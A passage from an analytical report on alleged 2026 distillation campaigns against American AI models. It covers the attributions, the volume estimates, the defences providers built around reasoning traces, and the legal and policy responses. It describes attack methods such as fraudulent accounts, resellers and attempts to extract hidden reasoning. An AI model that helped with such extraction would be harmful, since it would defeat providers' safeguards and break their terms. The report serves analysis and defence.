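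Some outside specialists found the accusations convincing. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, Helen Toner, a researcher on US-China competition in AI who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, saw "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models (Toner, 2026). In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, listed distillation as one of three ways Chinese developers try to catch up, along with industrial espionage and getting round limits on computing power. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government could do much and did not expect the April plan to worry China's laboratories.

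### The reports of autumn 2026

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory that named six companies. The table is based on the summary in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
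| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

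The agencies wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, but did not allege that it had ordered them. They also discussed DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, which excludes whatever the company spent on other models' outputs.

Two days later Anthropic published its September report, with accusations against seven Chinese companies. Five were also in the advisory. Anthropic added Xiaomi and SenseTime and did not mention StepFun. Its totals were far larger than in February:

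| Company | Exchanges, February post | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
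| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | | |

The daily averages assume that the May to July campaigns ran for all 92 days. Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the September total of 190 million, and at its peak it sent nearly 3 million requests a day. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with American models.

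OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in the first week of July. The operators sought the reasoning traces that OpenAI withholds. They did not break the company's encryption or access stored conversations.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees held classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and drew on the September advisory. The companies that gave them documents were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. These companies could show how American businesses use Chinese models, but would know little about how Chinese developers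 train them. The report adds little public evidence of its own on distillation.

### Replies from China

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations without addressing the details. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

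The Next Web reports that none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment. DeepSeek had, however, answered the earlier charge when the journal Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025. The company told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, and that the underlying base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. That reply covers one model and does not address the campaigns of 2026.

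A company's silence is weak evidence of whether it broke a provider's terms. A company that had broken them would have good reason to keep quiet, but so would an innocent one that expected sanctions whatever it said.

### American developers and each other's models

In the best-documented case between two American companies, Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. His admission is unusually good evidence because he was testifying under oath and against xAI's interest, but it doesn't show how much xAI distilled or how much it benefited.

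In *The distillation panic* on Interconnects, Lambert describes distilling from closed APIs as a long-standing grey area in the industry. Ai2 trained its Olmo models on outputs from a mixture of open and closed models. Nvidia distilled its recent Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models, so outputs also flow from Chinese models to American ones.

Anthropic's two reports accuse only Chinese companies. American rivals may have done nothing comparable, but Anthropic's methods would tend to miss it if they had. Its investigators look for false identities, resellers and access from countries where Anthropic does not sell. An American developer can train on answers bought through an ordinary account, and its traffic may look much like any other large customer's.

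### What account records can establish

The records are good evidence that somebody systematically collected a large number of outputs. Hundreds of accounts sending thousands of variations on one prompt are hard to explain as ordinary use. Providers might misread some of this traffic, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report the same kind of activity. The three share information about it, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Sharing helps them spot campaigns but makes their reports less independent.

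Identifying the company behind the requests is harder. Resellers mix the traffic of many customers, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts it attributes to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A match with a named researcher is therefore much stronger evidence than a match with a reseller's network. Anthropic declares "high confidence" in all its attributions, but outsiders cannot tell which ones are based on a match with a named researcher.

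Anthropic counted 3 million exchanges with Zhipu over ten days in June, and Zhipu used most of them to clean text it had already collected. Other developers had Claude grade answers, write tasks or build software for training models. Anthropic's totals include all these exchanges, so they overstate how much of Claude's own problem-solving the companies collected.

Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved these exchanges for training. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. At that rate, relayed requests would be about an eighth of its daily average.

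If this account is right, a researcher who compared the answers of Moonshot's online service with Claude's during that period might have been comparing Claude with itself, and could have mistaken the match for proof of distillation. A high benchmark score obtained through the service might also have partly reflected Claude's performance. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

The evidence is weakest on whether the outputs improved the finished models. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. An API provider does not ordinarily see a customer's training runs, but some of these customers had Claude work on theirs. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training. Such requests could reveal a good deal about where the data went, but not how the same model would have performed without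 it.

The accusers also have interests at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the teacher models and lose business to cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and it argued in February that people wrongly treat rapid Chinese progress as a sign that the controls have failed. That objection to the controls is far weaker if much of the progress came from American models. A large estimate of what distillation contributes therefore helps Anthropic's case, though the estimate could still be correct.

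Providers also have some incentives not to report or block distillation. A provider that reports a campaign admits that its controls failed, and distillers pay for what they use. According to 许, Anthropic has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of such traffic.

### How much text the campaigns produced

A count of exchanges is hard to interpret without their length. Lambert, on Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. In its February post, Anthropic attributed 16.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and MiniMax together, which would come to roughly 160 to 410 billion tokens. Lambert compares this with the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Ai2's Olmo 3, a set that a developer could reasonably make ten times larger. The two companies' total would be 8 to 20 times the size of Ai2's set.

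The assumption about length matters a great deal, because API software often sends the whole conversation again with each new request. In a coding session of 50 requests, the first message may pass through the model 50 times. A training set needs it once. If an average exchange added only 1,000 new tokens, the totals would be much smaller:

| Campaign | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 25,000 tokens |
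|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February post | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February post | 16.4 million | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 1,510 billion | 3,775 billion |

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* gives the government advisory's totals as billions of tokens from millions of requests. These totals are too imprecise to show whether the average request yielded a few hundred tokens or many thousands.

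Developers also discard much of what they collect. If Moonshot and MiniMax had kept one token in ten, they would have had 16 to 41 billion tokens left at the lengths Lambert assumed, about one to two times the size of the Olmo 3 set. This would still be a large contribution to a model's fine-tuning. DeepSeek's share in February was too small to matter much under any of these assumptions, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

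By September that judgement was out of date for DeepSeek. At the July rate, the company would have passed its February total in just over four hours. Even at 1,000 tokens an exchange, Alibaba's text would be seven times the size of the Olmo 3 set. The campaigns of mid-2026 were large enough to supply most of the fine-tuning text for a frontier model, so their size is no longer a reason to doubt that they mattered.

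### How much distillation contributed

The three American agencies say distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. In February, Lambert did not consider it a crucial factor in the abilities that Chinese companies add after pre-training, and he doubted that anyone could easily measure its benefit in months gained.

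According to CyberScoop, the agencies drew their conclusion from the scale of the campaigns, which is a doubtful inference. Lambert, who reports cases where a teacher's outputs made the student worse, calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Alibaba's 151 million exchanges show that it expected to benefit, since companies don't run thousands of accounts for months, and replace them whenever a provider bans them, for something they consider worthless. But they may have been wrong about the size of the benefit, or may have wanted the outputs mainly because they were cheap.

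Lambert adds that published Chinese research shows excellent systems for reinforcement learning, a training stage where text from a rival's model helps less. That argument does not depend on the February totals, so the larger September figures don't weaken it. Lambert does think distillation offers a considerable benefit in computing power, because a company that has money but can't buy enough chips can pay per request to use an American model. Getting access to a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

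The two positions differ less than they seem to if "core" refers to how routinely a company uses a rival's outputs and "crucial" to how much worse its models would be without them. A developer might use Claude at every stage of its pipeline and still lose little by switching to an open-weight teacher or to its own previous model. The dispute is about frontier models, and experiments with smaller models have given mixed results. CTGT's self-taught student matched the one trained on DeepSeek's answers, but DeepSeek's own small models improved far more by learning from a teacher than through reinforcement learning.

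Of the reported campaigns, Zhipu's comes closest to being linked to a particular ability. Anthropic reports that, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers made security puzzles from public data on software flaws, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the solutions. The House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a Claude model that Anthropic had kept from general release.

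The sequence fits the view that Zhipu gained the ability through distillation. But Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos, so Zhipu reached that level without outputs from the model it matched. Either the other American teacher was about as good at such tasks, or Zhipu gained a large part of the ability from its own training. Security puzzles suit reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked. Outsiders would need a version of the model trained without the American outputs to know which explanation is right.

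### Defences since August

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced much stronger protection for their models' reasoning traces. 许 describes three layers in Anthropic's protection, the first of which restricts access to the traces. API accounts created after 31 August can't alter the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, and older Claude models can't read the traces of newer ones. Anthropic has since extended the ban on altering conversations to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

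The second layer is a pair of classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts their false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but a service that handles ten million legitimate requests a day could still block up to 10,000 of them. The third layer discourages repeated attempts with tighter usage limits and, from 24 September, charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

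Anthropic estimates, from what it calls early evidence, that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. In Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have found a route that its systems miss.

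OpenAI measured how often its own testers succeeded in extracting reasoning from its models. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026). OpenAI also bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

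These rates apply to the methods OpenAI's testers tried, and a determined company may find others. But a distiller who needs 270 times as many attempts to get the same amount of reasoning is much easier to notice and ban. The two companies' figures therefore broadly support each other, although they measure different things.

A 99% cut in reasoning traces would reduce what a student can learn by less than 99%, because anyone with an account can still get the model's final answers, code, summaries and judgements of other answers. In Anthropic's experiment, summaries alone were enough to produce a strong student. Distillers can also switch to a different teacher model. Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable because of its safeguards against cyber misuse, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its employees considered less protected. Anthropic has urged other providers to adopt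 similar defences for this reason.

Defences against distillation can also harm honest customers. O'Shei objects that users are billed for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because a trace is often the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong. More troublingly, the agencies' advisory suggests that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

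### A possible test of dependence

The new defences might eventually show how much the followers depended on the outputs of American models. If they needed a steady supply of reasoning traces, their models should fall further behind once that supply shrinks, whereas the gap should stay about the same if they relied mainly on their own training.

A second change came almost at once. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies to have licences for their advanced chips. This will make the result harder to interpret, because a shortage of chips would also widen the gap. The two changes may reinforce each other, since a company short of chips has more use for a teacher model it can rent, and a company without one has to generate more of its training text on its own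 chips.

Anthropic's restrictions began about eleven weeks before the chip rule, which helps a little in separating their effects. But developers need months to turn data into a finished model, so the models of late 2026 were probably trained largely on outputs collected before the restrictions. Alibaba could go on using its 151 million exchanges for a long time, though they would gradually become less useful as newer American models gained abilities that the exchanges don't show.

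Comparing companies would be more informative than watching the average. The chip rule affects any Chinese developer that rents computing power abroad, while the loss of reasoning traces should most hurt the companies that had collected the most. If Alibaba and DeepSeek slipped further than Chinese developers of similar size that had made little use of Claude or GPT, the loss of traces would be a more likely cause than the chip rule. Declines concentrated in long programming tasks, where the hidden reasoning is most valuable, would also suggest this. Someone would first have to establish which companies did not train on American models' outputs, and Anthropic's account of resold transcripts shows how hard that would be.

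Each model's lag on Epoch's index is uncertain by two months, so the index could show a change from five months to ten but not one from five to six. The American companies could also slow down for other reasons, such as safety reviews, which would narrow the gap while the loss of traces widened it. The first models trained entirely after the defences took effect will probably appear in 2027.

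## Permission, law and fairness

Even if account records prove that a developer trained a model on a rival's outputs, whether it broke a law or acted unfairly depends mostly on how it got the outputs and what it had agreed to. No American court appears to have ruled on this kind of training, so lawyers reason from cases about scraped websites, pirated books and insurance quotes.

### Six sources of training text

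The cases in the table run roughly from the least disputed to the most.

| Source of the outputs | Permission | Likely legal claims | Who may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own teacher | Complete | None over the distillation | Nobody, apart from authors whose work the teacher copied |
| An open-weight teacher whose licence allows distillation | Yes, on the licence's conditions | Breach of the licence, if the developer ignores a condition | Nobody, unless the teacher itself came from unauthorised distillation |
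| AI-written text on the web | No agreement with the provider | Almost none for the provider; authors and site owners may have some | The provider, slightly, and authors whose work the crawler also collects |
| A paid API whose terms forbid competing models | To use the model, but not to train a rival | Breach of contract | The provider, which may lose part of its lead |
| Transcripts from a reseller | None from the provider, and often none from the users | Breach of contract by the reseller; few clear claims against the buyer | The provider, and the people who wrote the prompts |
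| Accounts under false identities | None, and often an explicit ban | Breach of contract, unauthorised computer access, perhaps misuse of trade secrets | The provider, and honest customers who face stricter checks |

*Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) counts distillation as authorised within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. Open licences differ in what they allow. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade developers to use its outputs to improve any other large language model. In July 2024 Meta dropped that ban for Llama 3.1, but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models to negotiate a separate deal once their revenue passes $20 million a year.

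The origins of an open-weight teacher can also be disputed. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that a top official accused Moonshot in July of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, which Moonshot disputes. An American company that trains on Kimi K3 under Moonshot's licence has made no promise to Anthropic, so Anthropic would have little basis to sue it even if the accusation is true. Variant's *License to Distill*, a legal analysis from an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the leading developers, predicts that those developers will lobby for national-security rules to close this gap.

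### What providers' terms forbid

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". According to Variant, the ban appears in both the commercial terms of June 2025, which govern the API, and the consumer terms of October 2025. Both also forbid customers from helping anyone else do this.

Other providers' restrictions differ in scope. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) compared the terms of eight developers. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 told customers not to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Microsoft's terms of July 2024 forbade customers to use data from its AI services to improve any other AI service, even indirectly. A small model that turns PDF files into text probably does not compete with OpenAI,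 so a developer could have trained one on GPT's answers without breaking OpenAI's rule, but training it on Copilot's answers would have broken Microsoft's.

These contracts usually give the customer whatever rights exist in the answers. Under OpenAI's terms the customer owns the output, and Anthropic assigns the customer its own interest, "if any". A customer may therefore publish an answer or sell it in a book, but training a rival model on it would still break the contract.

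### How strong the legal claims are

Variant separates access to a teacher model's outputs from training on them, and finds that providers have much stronger claims over access. The table compares an honest customer with someone who returns under a false name after the provider bans them.

| Claim | Paying customer who trains a rival model | Banned user with a false identity |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Weak | Weak |
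| Breach of the ban on training | Untested | Untested |
| Breach of the rules on accounts and resale | Does not apply | Strong |
| Trade secrets | Weak for ordinary answers | Untested, and better for hidden reasoning traces |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Weak | Strong, if the provider can prove a loss |

#### Copyright

American copyright law protects works by human authors. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. If someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words, so the poem has no human author. Henderson and Lemley conclude that providers cannot sue for infringement when somebody copies a model's answers. But Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, whom Variant cites, argue that the person who trains or prompts a machine is often involved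 closely enough to count as an author.

A provider might claim copyright in the weights instead. Since a distiller never sees the weights, the provider would have to argue that the answers derive from them as a film derives from a novel. The weights probably lack protection anyway, because an automated process sets them and copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation. A provider could also argue that its weights contain texts it owns. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any provider would, because this would support authors who sue AI companies on the grounds that the weights contain copies of their books.

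If a court found a valid copyright, the distiller would plead fair use, a rule that permits some copying for new purposes. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2025), a federal court rejected that defence for a company that had copied a publisher's summaries of legal points to train a rival research tool. But people had written those summaries, and the judge limited the ruling to AI that does not generate text. The appeal was still undecided in the summer of 2026, according to Variant.

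Providers also have reason to avoid this argument. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a court ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, before the company settled claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion. A provider that asked for a narrow reading of fair use against a distiller would weaken its own defence against authors. Variant notes that a distilled model competes with its teacher more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel, which might help the provider.

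The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, so it probably does not help a provider whose model's answers have no copyright. Patent law is also a poor fit for claims against distillation, and Sokhansanj notes that the leading developers have not alleged that distillation infringes their patents.

#### Breach of contract

American courts generally enforce online terms if the user clicked to accept them, so they would probably enforce the rules on accurate account details, shared logins and resale. It is less certain that they would enforce the ban on training.

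One obstacle is preemption, the doctrine that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. In X v. Bright Data (2024), the social network X tried to use its terms to stop Bright Data from scraping posts that X did not claim to own. The judge ruled against X because enforcing its terms would have given it a copyright owner's power to exclude others. AI providers are in a similar position, since they assign ownership of the answers to customers but forbid using them to train competing models.

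Most courts, though, let contract claims proceed, because the plaintiff must prove that this particular defendant made a promise and broke it. The judge in X v. Bright Data also distinguished terms that a website imposes on everyone from contracts that experienced companies negotiate. A paid API account on standard terms falls somewhere between the two.

Anthropic is arguing for preemption in another case. Reddit sued it for scraping posts in violation of Reddit's user agreement, and Anthropic replied that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court. The judge's reasoning would help Anthropic if it ever sued a distiller. However, the ruling settled only which court should hear the case, and Anthropic has raised preemption again in state court.

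A distiller could also challenge the ban on competing models under antitrust law. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious of a seller who requires all its buyers not to compete with it. In Crowder v. LinkedIn (2024), a judge let a claim proceed that alleged LinkedIn had offered API access to companies that promised not to build competing products. No court has decided whether such a condition is unlawful. A distiller would also have to show harm to competition as a whole, which is hard when customers can choose among several leading providers and many open-weight models.

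Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so a developer that collects a chatbot's answers from the public web has promised the provider nothing. Henderson and Lemley point out that providers' terms do not pass with the output to whoever obtains it next, unlike some restrictions on land, which pass to the next owner. A developer that buys transcripts from a reseller is protected in the same way, unless the provider can show that the two acted together.

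A provider that proves a breach may still recover little money. The judge in X v. Bright Data also rejected X's claim over improper access, because the only losses X described in any detail came from the copying. A provider that charged the distiller for every request might struggle to show what the access alone had cost it. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2024 that no developer had sued for damages or sought a court order to enforce such terms, and that providers had only suspended accounts.

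#### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep private. The law forbids acquiring it by improper means, including misrepresentation. A model's weights and training methods clearly qualify, but a distiller sees only the model's answers, which anyone with an account can get.

Providers' best precedent is Compulife v. Newman (2020), in which the defendants had used bots to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The federal appeals court held that the database as a whole could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that taking so much of it by bot could be improper. A provider could argue that millions of answers reveal a model in the same way. Sokhansanj doubts this argument because Compulife concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

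Sokhansanj also wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could get hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. That is now out of date, because the campaign that OpenAI reported in September was aimed at its hidden reasoning traces, and the company's own testers could extract them from GPT-6 Astra. Because providers work so hard to protect these traces, the traces look much more like secrets than ordinary answers do. No court has yet ruled on this point. The closest pending case may be OpenEvidence v. Doximity, in which a medical AI company alleges that a competitor used false professional credentials to extract its model's hidden instructions.

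#### Computer access and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate it merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. A customer who trains a rival model on answers from a valid account may break the contract, but probably does not violate the Act.

The legal position changes once the provider cuts off access. In scraping cases, courts have accepted that someone who returns through fake accounts after a ban is entering without authorisation. In United States v. Cuomo, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to get protected records. These rulings fit the alleged campaigns well, in which operators replaced accounts as fast as providers banned them.

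To sue under the act, a provider must prove a loss of at least $5,000. Some courts count only harm to the computer systems, and a paying customer's requests cause none. Others count the cost of investigating the intrusion and strengthening defences. On that view, a few weeks of one engineer's time would be enough to meet the threshold.

Deception also matters in claims of unjust enrichment, which allege that someone gained a benefit unfairly. A court dismissed such a claim against Meta because the authors who sued complained only of copying. Reddit's claim against Anthropic survived a ruling on which court should hear it because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had evaded technical safeguards and misrepresented its conduct.

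Winning in court would not solve the main problem for American providers, because most of the companies they accuse are in China, where American judgments are very hard to enforce. A domestic rival would be much easier to sue, but it would probably have used an ordinary paid account, and the claims are weakest in that case.

#### A ruling in Germany

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a German ruling of November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of protected song lyrics and that reproducing them infringed copyright. The decision protects songwriters and gives OpenAI no rights in ChatGPT's answers. But if a student model learned the lyrics from its teacher and repeated them, the songwriters could sue the student's developer too.

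Training in a country with permissive copyright law may not avoid that risk. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) argues that if a model contains copies of protected works, its developer may face claims in each country where it distributes the model. Providers may not get stronger copyright protection for their own models abroad either, since Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who doubt that Canadian or European Union copyright protects model weights.

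### Bills, lists and sanctions in Washington

Because existing law is a weak tool against Chinese companies, American politicians have proposed new measures. Most were still proposals in early December 2026.

The most prominent bill is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed-source American models (U.S. Congress, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

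According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible and the networks that supply false accounts. It would have to publicly list them, then report to Congress 30 days later and annually for three years. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The president could also choose to freeze their property. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million from 2026 to 2031.

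The assessment required by the bill may be its most useful part for the wider dispute. Just Security expects it to cover how much each company depends on distillation. Public evidence on this is poor, and the government can draw on intelligence that outsiders cannot see. The report would be more persuasive if the government published some of the evidence.

The bill still had to pass the House and Senate. Just Security reported in the spring that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The Washington Sun reported that, as of 3 December, Congress was weighing stricter chip controls for the defence bill.

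Two bipartisan bills would help companies defend themselves against distillation. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let AI companies share more information about distillation campaigns and other threats, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Companies have been cautious about sharing this information because antitrust law can penalise agreements between competitors. An October bill would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write guidance on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

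The government has acted against several of the accused companies, but on other grounds.

| Date | Action | Stated ground or result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce Department puts Zhipu on the Entity List | Helping to modernise China's military |
| June 2026 | Pentagon designates Alibaba a "Chinese military company" | Alleged military ties |
| June 2026 | Interagency panel approves listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms | Administration holds off to avoid friction with Beijing |
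| November 2026 | Commerce Department lists Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore | Risk that it would divert advanced chips |

*US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) covers the military list, and *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) covers the delayed listings. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* gives the grounds for the November decision. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips and will contest the listing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the list over distillation.

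Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would not by itself stop distillation. Anthropic's September report accused Zhipu of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026, well over a year after the Commerce Department listed it. The list restricts what American suppliers may send to a company, but a customer using a false identity is already hiding from the supplier. Listing might still make distillation more expensive, because a company needs chips to train a student model.

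Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends that the US government start with the Entity List, then sanction individual researchers and account resellers, and freeze the companies' own assets only if the campaigns continue. It argues that technical defences do not deter distillers, who have much to gain and almost nothing to lose, but acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. In April, the White House committed only to "explore a range of measures". Chinese state media objected to the idea of sanctions in the summer, as in China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

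### Free-riding and the spread of knowledge

The strongest complaint about distillation is economic. The owner of a teacher model expects to recover its costs from subscriptions and API fees, and a competitor that trains on the model's answers and releases its own model for free can take away the owner's customers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) adds that developers spend heavily on private training data, and that a teacher able to reproduce this data would pass some of it to any student.

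Defenders of distillation reply that nobody owns everything others learn from their work. Henderson and Lemley point out that a dictionary's publisher cannot stop readers from using a word they found there. Variant compares distillation to a philosophy course, in which students learn in one semester what took the professor years to learn. Both Variant and Sokhansanj fear that a few companies with the most chips and data will control AI if challengers cannot learn from the leading models.

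Comparing distillation to learning from a professor leaves out the contract. Students make no promise to stay out of teaching, but API customers promise not to train a rival model on the answers. The fee covers use of the answers, but the provider has refused to sell the right to compete with it by using them. A distiller who dislikes those terms could use an open-weight teacher instead, though it might be weaker.

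The strength of the complaint depends on how distillation affects investment. If it took away so much revenue that nobody could afford to train the next teacher model, distillers would lose too. There is little sign of this so far, since the best models kept improving at least as fast as before while the alleged distillation campaigns grew. A smaller loss could still be unfair to the provider, but would not by itself justify a law that restricts everyone.

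### Developers who trained on other people's writing

Critics say AI companies cannot complain about copying after training on other people's work without permission. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* counts more than a hundred pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI. In one from October 2026, the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley seek nearly $50 million from Anthropic, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. When Anthropic published its first accusations in February, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

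Just Security replies that the Chinese companies got past access controls with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. American courts can also hold American developers responsible for infringement, but can do little to companies in China. The article adds that the government has its own interest in keeping advanced capabilities out of the Chinese military, regardless of how the American companies behaved.

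This answers part of the charge. Anthropic's past copying does not entitle anyone to open accounts under false names. But the difference in methods is smaller than the reply suggests, since Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement concerned pirated books, and Reddit alleges that the company evaded the site's technical safeguards.

The charge is much stronger against the ban on training itself. Authors who published their work on the web did not agree to AI training, and developers say they need no agreement because training is fair use. They can't easily argue that a customer who paid for an answer does wrong by training on it, unless the wrong is simply breaking a promise not to. Chinese developers face a similar objection when they restrict their own models, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3.

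### Safeguards and military use

Anthropic warns that models built by unauthorised distillation lack their teachers' safeguards, and experiments give this some support. But the same danger arises when a developer releases an unsafe model that it trained from scratch or distilled with permission from an open-weight teacher. A ban on unauthorised distillation would miss those two cases, whereas a rule about the safety of released models would cover all three.

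The military argument has a similar limit. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Those contracts are a reason to worry about what the models can do, however they gained those abilities. Distillation matters to the extent that it made the models more capable, which outsiders have not been able to measure. Sokhansanj therefore proposes that a government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, find out whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models already provide the same help.

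### The people whose conversations are in the data

Most of the argument is between companies, but transcripts also contain what users wrote. SenseTime allegedly bought conversations, and Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed customer requests to Claude. A customer who asked Moonshot's chatbot about an illness or a contract might not have known that a different company in another country would receive the question.

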